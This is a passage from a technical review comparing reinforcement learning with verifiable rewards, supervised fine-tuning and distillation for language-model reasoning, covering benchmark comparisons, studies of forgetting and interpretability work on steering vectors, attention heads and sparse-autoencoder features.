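Differences between steps appear only on average. In the multiplication example, the chance of success was 0.8 after 68, 0.1 after 58 and 0.45 overall. With GRPO's standardised rewards, a trace gets an advantage of about +1.11 if it succeeds and −0.90 if it fails. The average advantage for 68 is 0.8 × 1.11 − 0.2 × 0.90, or about +0.70, and for 58 it is about −0.70. If the model also writes a remark that doesn't affect the answer, the chance of success after it stays at 0.45, so the remark's average advantage is zero.

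If a model can answer without its trace, every step is like that remark. The reward then does nothing to keep the steps true or even to keep the model writing them, and only a KL penalty holds them near their starting form. As one would expect, Yu and colleagues saw traces shrink to vague plans or a placeholder. A false step that usually comes before a correct answer will even gain probability, because the checker does not evaluate the step.

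The test with corrupted rewards can't settle the dispute alone, because someone can defend the new-capability account without claiming that RLVR supervises the reasoning steps. They can hold, as the DeepSeek team does, that leaving the steps unsupervised lets the model find its own.

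## Training methods compared on the same model

When researchers train copies of one model with reinforcement learning (RL) and with supervised fine-tuning, the RL copy usually does better on tasks outside the training set and forgets less. Most of these comparisons change both the training data and the objective. Later studies that separate the two find that much of RL's advantage comes from the data, mainly from training on text the model wrote itself. RLHF also trains on the model's own text, so this advantage can't make reasoning training different in kind. The dispute depends more on two rarer comparisons, one that keeps RLHF's reward and adds a reasoning trace, and one that applies the same measure to mathematics and instruction following.

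### A card game with a changed rule

In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 × 1 − 6 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule, the same formula becomes 3 × 13 × 1 − 6, which equals 33, while 6 × (13 − 1) / 3 would be correct. In a second task, the model had to navigate city streets using compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or used a different city.

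Both copies started from the same checkpoint, which already had some SFT, and got equal compute. The table gives success in per cent on the changed versions:

| Task and change | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
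| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures for new directions measure single moves. With images, neither copy of the model completed more than 1 per cent of whole routes under the new rule. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so the percentages for RL represent a rise from 3 completed routes to 14, and those for SFT a drop of one route.

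The direction of the results is consistent, but the two copies learned from very different data. SFT used one ideal answer per problem, while RL used the model's own attempts. After each failed attempt, the checker added a message to the prompt, for up to five attempts at a hand of cards. The card test also allowed several attempts and required only one success, which favoured a skill that only the RL copy had practised. When Chu and colleagues gave RL a single attempt per hand, it gained only 0.48 points under the new card values, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts and the same compute.

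They also tried SFT on records that contained mistakes and checker messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself. But the set of records was fixed, so the control doesn't test the effect of fresh samples.

RL also needed SFT to get started. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the original model's responses were rambling and the checker found no formula to grade. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT, and the model kept applying the old rule. Responses in both tasks are a few lines of structured text, so the study compares RL with SFT in general and doesn't compare training on long reasoning with other methods.

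### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training can also damage unrelated skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They ran SFT and GRPO dozens of times with different settings so they could compare runs with the same score on the new task. The GRPO runs kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT runs lost some of theirs. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on those benchmarks.

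The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a toy task, where a small network had to tell odd from even handwritten digits and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one.

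The toy task has many fully correct solutions, and Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which was closest to the original network. SFT on labels from that solution caused less forgetting than RL did. When they used SFT to train another model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, it matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. The outputs a model learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm for this balance.

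In the earlier example with three traces, the model starts with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 for the correct traces A and B, and 0.6 for the wrong one. Distributions that are always correct differ in their KL divergence from this starting point. The closest one keeps A and B at 1:3 and has a divergence of log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. The divergence is 1.20 if all the probability is on B, and 2.30 if it is all on A. SFT on a teacher's solution moves the model to whichever trace the teacher happened to write.

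Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient reaches the closest solution. Their proof treats training as alternating between filtering samples and refitting the model to them. In the example, small gradient steps instead drift towards B, which is still much closer than A. The proof also uses KL in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though in the toy task both directions predicted it almost equally well.

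A small distance from the starting model is consistent with RL as reweighting, but it doesn't rule out a large gain. In the five-step example of Wang and colleagues, training made success 70 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.0024 to 0.168. The smallest KL divergence that allows this gain is about 0.56, less than any of the three distances above.

### Fresh samples or negative examples

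GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the forgetting: it trains on fresh samples from the model, and it pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions:

| | Fixed answers from outside | Fresh answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | SFT: forgot more | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: forgot little |
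| Correct and wrong answers | SimPO: forgot more | GRPO: forgot little |

SimPO is an offline method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The fresh samples, not the negative examples, accounted for the difference. REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on successful answers with continual resampling, so a form of SFT did as well as GRPO on this measure.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with larger models and other tasks. (This is Howard Chen's group at Princeton, not the one that studied diversity collapse.) They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, then measured the change on that task and the average change on the others, including two safety tests. The SFT data were correct answers from a 70B Llama model. Each cell gives the change on the trained task,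 then the change elsewhere, in points:

| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
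| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most rows, but they often learned much less, most obviously Llama on Countdown. GRPO's way of computing advantages therefore seems to affect how much a model learns, but not how much it forgets. That would fit the earlier calculation that GRPO gives hard problems far more weight than REINFORCE does, although different learning rates might narrow the gap in learning. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following.

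RL's resistance to forgetting is much the same for instruction following as for Countdown. If it were specific to reasoning, it would probably be weaker or absent for instruction following, which RLHF and ordinary SFT have always covered.

Chen, Razin and colleagues also varied how recently the training samples were generated. SFT on correct answers that the initial model generated once, before training, still caused a lot of forgetting. Generating new answers with the current model at the start of every epoch, as STaR does, prevented most of the forgetting, and accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of SFT on the larger model's answers.

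SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers still caused forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. A lemma in that paper shows that filtering a model's own answers for correctness yields the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. The most likely reason it doesn't is that training on a finite set overshoots this distribution. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced the forgetting, which partly supports this explanation, but the model then never reached the same accuracy. Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments.

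They base a different explanation on a simulation in which bell curves stand for old and new knowledge. If the model is a single bell curve, the RL objective loses slightly more of the old knowledge than the SFT objective for the same gain (0.70 against 0.64). If the model starts with separate curves for old and new knowledge, RL moves the new curve and leaves the old one almost untouched, while SFT takes 0.12 from the old one. A language model is surely more like the second case, though two bell curves are a very simple stand-in for a language model.

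Fresh samples seem to matter for reasoning performance as well as for forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* compares continual resampling with a version that collects a batch equivalent to 50 training steps, trains on it for one epoch and repeats this seven times. Both versions kept only correct traces of up to 3,500 tokens. The paper attributes the advantage of its method, and of RL methods for shortening traces, mainly to fresh data. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead starts with outside solutions and uses sampling to turn them into text closer to what the model would write, leaving the SFT loss unchanged.

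### Equal numbers of traces

A typical comparison also gives RL far more text than SFT. If GRPO samples eight traces per problem and SFT gets one solution, RL trains on eight times as many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on competition mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on twelve other benchmarks in areas such as science, planning and language understanding. GRPO raised the average from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other benchmarks.

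With one correct trace per problem, SFT roughly matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse elsewhere. Hou and colleagues then increased the number of traces:

- About 39,000 traces, which matched the number of correct ones in the GRPO run, brought SFT close to GRPO on the other tests.
- About 138,000 traces, which matched the total, brought it level or slightly ahead.
- The same number, with 90 per cent from the GRPO-trained model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, gave a better average than GRPO.

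In the larger sets, about 98,000 of the traces had wrong answers. SFT raised the probability of these traces, whereas GRPO would have lowered it, yet performance outside mathematics still improved. Hou and colleagues suggest that such traces contain many correct steps. This is consistent with the earlier finding that SFT on long traces with wrong answers works almost as well as SFT on traces with correct answers.

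They conclude that SFT can generalise as well as RL, but the best data came mostly from a model that RL had already trained. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what RL produced, as the similar test in *RL's Razor* did, but not that SFT could have produced it. A more direct test would try to match the results with SFT on correct traces from the untrained model, resampled as it improves, though that is close to RL.

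Answer format may also explain some of the gap outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2 per cent, the GRPO model scored 45.7, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem scored 1.1. Random guessing would give about 10 per cent, so the last model was probably writing answers that the grading program couldn't read. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether SFT memorises.

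Hou and colleagues think larger sets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had another model label the methods in each trace, which gave 138, most of them rare. Models trained on more traces used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them. This is only a correlation, since adding traces changes many other things, and they did not remove the rare methods from a large set to see whether the gain disappeared.

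### Traces from a stronger teacher

Distillation trains a model on data generated by another model. The DeepSeek team trained one copy of a 32B Qwen model with large-scale RL and another with SFT on traces from R1, and the distilled copy was clearly better at reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, also notes that distillation can beat RL in relatively small models. It describes SFT's weaker generalisation as a likely limitation, however, and proposes filtering the data to overcome it.

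The distilled model in the DeepSeek comparison benefited from RL indirectly, because it was trained on the outputs of R1, a much larger model whose own training included a great deal of RL. This weakens the argument, sometimes made from this result, that SFT is better than RL. For a developer with a small model and access to a strong one, distillation is the better choice. The comparison does little to settle the dispute, because it mainly confirms a point both accounts accept, that outside traces can supply steps a small model rarely finds for itself.

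Training on another model's traces can also hurt accuracy. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's traces and tracked its accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy fell for the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, then slipped again as the model overfitted. They attribute the initial fall to the model losing its own effective style before it had mastered R1's very different one. RL after this SFT did not consistently beat RL alone.

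Their remedy trains on both kinds of data at once, with a loss of

(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × SFT loss

and reduces μ as training goes on. Each token in the SFT part also gets a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model currently gives it. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so the model learns most from tokens it finds plausible but uncertain. Zhang, Xie and colleagues report better results than with SFT followed by RL. The weighting gives up some of what makes distillation special, because it nearly ignores the tokens that the student would almost never have written.

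### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Before reasoning models, the main question about training on traces was whether to grade the steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on answers alone with feedback on steps, using school word problems. Answer feedback produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels, but more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning unless a learned reward model replaced the step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected human labels for the steps of harder problems and trained reward models to choose the best of many solutions. The model trained on step labels chose better than the one trained on answer labels. They did not use it to train the solver by RL, so their result is about recognising good solutions rather than learning to write them.

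These results fit the later experiments with word problems, where rewards for steps improved accuracy by a few per cent and reduced missing steps. They also complicate the claim that RL generalises because of outcome rewards. In Chu and colleagues' street task, RL rewarded individual steps, giving the model a point for every correct move and taking one away for every wrong move, and the gains from RL appeared there too.

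Grading each step is the most literal way to apply shaping to intermediate steps. But R1-Zero was trained without step labels, so the view that chain-of-thought training is the same shaping applied to intermediate steps can't depend on step-by-step grading.

### Long traces with a preference reward

A chat model trained with RLHF and a reasoning model trained with RLVR usually differ both in their reward and in whether they use a long reasoning trace, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

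In 2025 a group at Princeton tested a method they called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The model writes a long reasoning trace before it replies to an ordinary request, and a preference reward model of the kind used in RLHF scores the reply. Models trained this way did better on chat benchmarks than models trained with standard RLHF and no reasoning trace.

Writing a trace can help even when nothing checks the answer, so some of the advantage of reasoning models over older chat models probably comes from the trace rather than the verifiable reward. Supporters of the new-capability account can say that learning to think before replying is new, whatever the reward. Supporters of the same-shaping account can answer that the objective is exactly the one used in RLHF, applied to a longer text. Neither argument settles the question, because a longer text also uses more computation,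 which could explain the improvement. A fair control would give the model without traces the same number of tokens, for instance by letting it write several replies and having the reward model choose one.

Yu and colleagues found that, with a checker's reward, traces helped on some groups of tasks but not on others. A trace is therefore useful only for problems that need one, and its contribution is separate from the reward's.

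### How much information adaptation takes

Another way to compare reasoning with older kinds of fine-tuning is to ask how much has to be added to a pretrained model for each. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only brings them to the surface. This is the same-shaping account in a general form, but "knowledge" and "surface" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a number of bits:

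C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of the information the task requires. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Each recorded length is therefore an upper limit on the shortest possible length. Some programs put examples in the prompt, others fine-tuned the model on stored examples, and others added a small set of new weights.

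Stored text counts at its size after compression by the model itself, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A 100-token solution takes 100 bits if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.5, and about 332 bits if it assigns each 0.1.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K's school maths problems before adaptation. A program of only 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the 32B version of Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. Most of the smaller program's bits were the Python script itself.

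For the dispute, the more useful figures are those for mathematics and instruction following side by side:

| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, best score with random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, best score after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Program length for that score | 5 million bits | 25 million bits |
| SmolLM3 3B, best score after pretraining | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B, best score after all later training | 82.8% | 70.5% |

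The pattern is the same in both columns. Pretraining makes a good score reachable, but only with a fairly long program. After the developers' fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly help, because the model already performs close to its best. On these figures, mathematics needed a fifth as much information as instruction following for Olmo 3. If reasoning required a different kind of addition to the model, one might have expected mathematics to need more.

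This slightly favours the same-shaping account. The developers had included training data for both tasks in their fine-tuning, which would shorten the programs whether or not the model had learned anything general. That fine-tuning also combined several methods, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training on reasoning traces. GSM8K is easy by current standards, and the number of bits needed for competition mathematics could be very different. The limits may also be loose. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the shortest program that reached the best score after pretraining took 50 billion bits, about the size of all the model's weights.

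A more basic problem is that the definition counts a program's length but not its running time. A program of only a few megabytes could contain a set of problems with answers and a few pages of code for GRPO, and train the model for weeks before it answered anything. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since the rules of Go and a self-play algorithm fit in a very short program. Low task complexity means that the model needs little outside information, but it may still have had to work out a great deal from that information.

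## What changes inside the model

The length of an adapting program measures how much outside information a model needs, but not which of its computations change. To study those changes, researchers compare the internals of a base model with those of its trained version. Most of their results suggest that RLVR mainly changes when a model uses computations it already had, and that distillation changes more. Evidence that RLVR builds new structure is weak so far, though some of the methods are poorly suited to detecting such structure.

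These studies share three tools. All three work with activations, the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer of a transformer computes for every token. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A steering vector is a direction in this space that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, to make some behaviour more likely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from just a few of them. People can often recognise what a feature stands for. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a calculation contains a mistake. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

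### Where the predictions differ

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL and DAPO, with the base model. At every token in the trained models' solutions to AIME 2024 problems, it measured how much the trained and base models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same measure as in the earlier test of causal importance. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. A version trained with SFT diverged from the base model at many more positions.

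They then had one model write the solution but let the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold:

| Main writer | Chooser at divergent positions | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
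| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens thus accounts for nearly all of the gain, much as in the earlier experiment with substituted tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of permitted changes, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token.

At divergent positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. The base model had given that token a probability below 0.01 in only about 5 per cent of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects among plausible tokens and seldom promotes implausible ones. They add that the rare promotions may still matter, since the stronger model makes more of them.

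This is good evidence for sharpening at the level of single tokens, but weaker evidence for sharpening of whole solutions, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If the base model gave each of 38 changed tokens a probability of 0.3, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The base model's actual success rate is far higher, at 8 per cent of attempts, because many other routes lead to the answer.

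Agreement at most positions is also limited evidence that the models work the same way internally, because much of a solution is easy to predict from the text before it. Any competent model will predict the second half of an equation it has just begun. The differences at the few other positions could come from a new computation, such as one that estimates whether the current approach is working, and comparing output probabilities can't rule this out.

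### A base model steered by its trained version

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its trained version from parts that people can understand. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Find the kinds of reasoning step. The trained model writes traces for about 12,000 questions, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. They train a sparse autoencoder on these averages with a very small dictionary, of 5 to 15 features in the versions they finally used. Each feature defines a category of step. Another language model names the categories from example sentences, with results such as "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition".
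2. Learn to induce each kind of step in the base model. The base model reads the trained model's traces, and the researchers note every token where its own first choice would have been different. The autoencoder assigns a category to each of these tokens. For each category, training then finds a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the trained model's token. A small additional network sets the strength of the push.
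3. Combine the two models in a hybrid. The base model writes a new solution while the trained model reads along. When both have the same first choice for the next token, the hybrid writes that token. When they disagree, the autoencoder reads a category from the trained model's activations, and the base model chooses its token under the influence of that category's vector.

The categories are reasonably reliable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, an average of 93 per cent of the features matched between runs. A person also named 15 of the categories without seeing the automatic names, and their names agreed fully with the automatic ones for eight categories and partly for six.

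The result they report is the share of the training gain that the hybrid recovers. Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1 per cent of MATH500, its RL-trained version 95.8 per cent and the hybrid 81.8 per cent, so the hybrid recovered 20.7 of 34.7 points, or 60 per cent. The table gives the MATH500 scores for all nine pairs, and the average share recovered over MATH500, GSM8K and another set of competition problems:

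| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
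| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The four RL-trained models average 76 per cent. For the four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500. Including the third benchmark lowers that average to about 8 per cent. The hybrids for the distilled models had the lower average even though they steered more tokens, about 12 to 24 per cent compared with about 5 to 12 per cent for the RL-trained models.

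Control experiments on two of the RL pairs show that the hybrid's performance depends on the vectors. The full hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gain on GSM8K and MATH500 for these pairs. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

In one MATH500 problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. With steering, the hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. Its reasoning was informal, since it checked these values at only three points and never proved that nothing larger was possible.

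### Does reinforcement learning only teach when?

Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This inference is questionable because the hybrid relies heavily on the trained model, and because the RL-trained and distilled models differ in more than their training method.

The hybrid writes a token without steering only if both models rank it first. The base model never has to detect that it is about to go wrong, because comparison with the trained model reveals every disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors can't carry enough information to supply the answers, but the choice of where to steer and with which vector carries information too. In a solution of 500 tokens, with 12 per cent steered and ten categories to choose from, those choices can carry up to about 460 bits, and an answer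 between 0 and 999 takes only 10. The hybrid probably isn't copying answers, because a vector for "Performing Calculations" is a very clumsy way to convey a digit. But it does receive a running assessment of its work from a better model, and that assessment may contain much of what training added.

The size of the gain also depends on the prompts. The trained models were told to reason step by step, while the base models were given only the question so that the vectors, not the prompt, would bring out the reasoning. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any steering. For the 32B RL pair, steering at random positions still recovered 28 per cent of the gain, which suggests that some of it comes from a general push towards working in steps.

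The two groups are hard to compare because distillation also brings in R1's style and long traces, as in the earlier comparisons with RL, and because some of the base models differ. The 32B pairs avoid the second problem because they share a base model, and their trained versions reach similar accuracy. In these pairs, the hybrid recovered 60 per cent of the RL-trained model's gain on MATH500 and 15 per cent of the distilled model's. This is the best evidence in the study that the two kinds of training do something different.

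Even so, the difference may reflect how far each method moves the model. The studies of forgetting found that RL tends to leave a model closer to its starting point than SFT on outside text does, and a few steering vectors can reproduce a small change more easily than a large one, whatever each method teaches. For the 14B distilled pair, restating the problem made up 82 per cent of the steered tokens on MATH500, which looks more like R1's writing style than new mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues accept that low recovery could reflect limits of their vectors rather than new mechanisms. One could test this by training the base model with SFT on traces from the RL-trained model. If the hybrid then recovered about as much as it does for RL, the source of the text would explain the result better than the training algorithm.

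On MATH500, the hybrids recovered 95 and 83 per cent of the gain for the two smallest RL-trained models, but only 50 and 60 per cent for the 7B and 32B models, which also had larger gains in points. Something other than the timing of a few kinds of step may therefore contribute to the larger gains.

A model that knows how to check a result but not when to check it will often submit wrong answers. Learning to check at the right moment might be the chaining of skills that Setlur and Kumar describe. The hybrid experiment supports the same-shaping account of where the individual steps come from, but a defender of the new-capability account can reply that the base model lacked the ability to organise them.

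### A direction that only works after training

The DeepSeek team described changing strategy as one of the abilities that emerged from training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one form of this, backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

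They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 of the distilled model's traces. They averaged the activations in a window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector for whatever tends to precede backtracking. Since they could also run the base model on the same traces, they could compute one vector from its activations and another from the distilled model's.

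Both vectors made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, to a similar degree, but neither made the base model backtrack. The vectors' cosine similarity was about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0. The base-model vector probably represents something more abstract than the word "wait", because it did not work by directly raising that word's probability.

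The base model thus already represents something that precedes backtracking, perhaps a sign of uncertainty in the text, but this representation doesn't make it backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. This also helps explain why the hybrid recovered nothing on the same pair of models. The base model had at least one of the relevant representations, but apparently not the mechanism that turns it into backtracking.

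The study covers a single distilled model, so it gives little direct evidence about RLVR. Counting two words is also a rough measure of backtracking, though Ward and colleagues found it acceptable when compared with human and GPT-4o judgements. The direction was active throughout the traces, often where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals. Adding random noise to the activations also made "Wait" more frequent, although the steering vector had a clearly larger effect.

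A related result suggests that such a connection can be small. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. In effect, it connects one existing direction to another, because it adds a multiple of b to the output when the input to that part of the network points along a, and does almost nothing otherwise.

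### Heads and features that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report structures that weren't visible before training. (This is a different Park from the one who studied Countdown trees.) In *Thinking Sparks!*, they looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributes to the output and kept the most important ones, which together form a circuit. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

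During SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long mathematical solutions, many attention heads emerged, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most stayed in the circuit. During GRPO, far fewer emerged, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly improves the use of existing pathways and doesn't build new ones. On this interpretation, the evidence for new structure comes mainly from SFT and distillation.

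To test whether emergent heads matter, they switched off between about 5 and 10 of them in two distilled models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, heads off | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B, heads off | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

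The smaller model got worse on all four benchmarks, but the larger one improved on three of them. The AIME scores changed by one to four problems. In the smaller model, switching off heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered GPQA and AMC scores more than switching off the emergent ones. These results don't establish that the emergent heads are responsible for the new reasoning. When Park and colleagues switched off about ten of the heads that had emerged in their own SFT run, scores fell close to zero, but this could also mean that the model needs those heads for writing in general.

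Emergent heads already exist in the base model, and a head enters the circuit when its estimated importance passes a cut-off. Park and colleagues built the circuits by contrasting each model's typical way of starting an answer, such as "To determine" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the distilled one. Some emergent heads may therefore contribute more to the conversational style than to the reasoning.

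*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that RLVR "appears to construct from scratch". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and tracked the features of a sparse autoencoder across 29 checkpoints. They scored each feature by roughly its share of all activation on words typical of reasoning, minus its share on other words. The scores of the 13 features started near zero and rose steadily.

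A feature can be active and still score near zero. If it accounts for 0.2 per cent of the activation on both kinds of word, its score is about zero however strongly it fires. Training could then raise the score just by making the feature more selective. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the final checkpoint, so its dictionary describes the trained model best. The earliest checkpoint they show already has two training steps. Since they picked 13 features out of 24,576 for their upward trend, random drift could account for some of those trends.

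The features are modest. One responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, and another to "we can write" before an equation. Qwen's base models write such phrases readily, so RLVR is more likely to have changed when the models use them than to have created the ability to write them.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model separately on problems it had initially solved in all eight attempts, in some of them, or in none. They then counted the features that emerged in only one of the three runs. The hardest problems produced 35, the middle group 4 and the easiest 5. Yet the average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.9 to 38.1 after training on the middle group, and only to 31.9 after training on the hardest. Many of the features strengthened by training on hard problems responded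 to surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry. The number of new features, counted this way, is therefore a poor sign of better reasoning.

### Error detection over 13 checkpoints

A model that has become a better reasoner might also represent its mistakes more clearly. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, using GSM8K. They took problems the model had solved correctly, planted an error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model write the rest of the solution. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to distinguish activations in corrupted solutions from those in clean ones.

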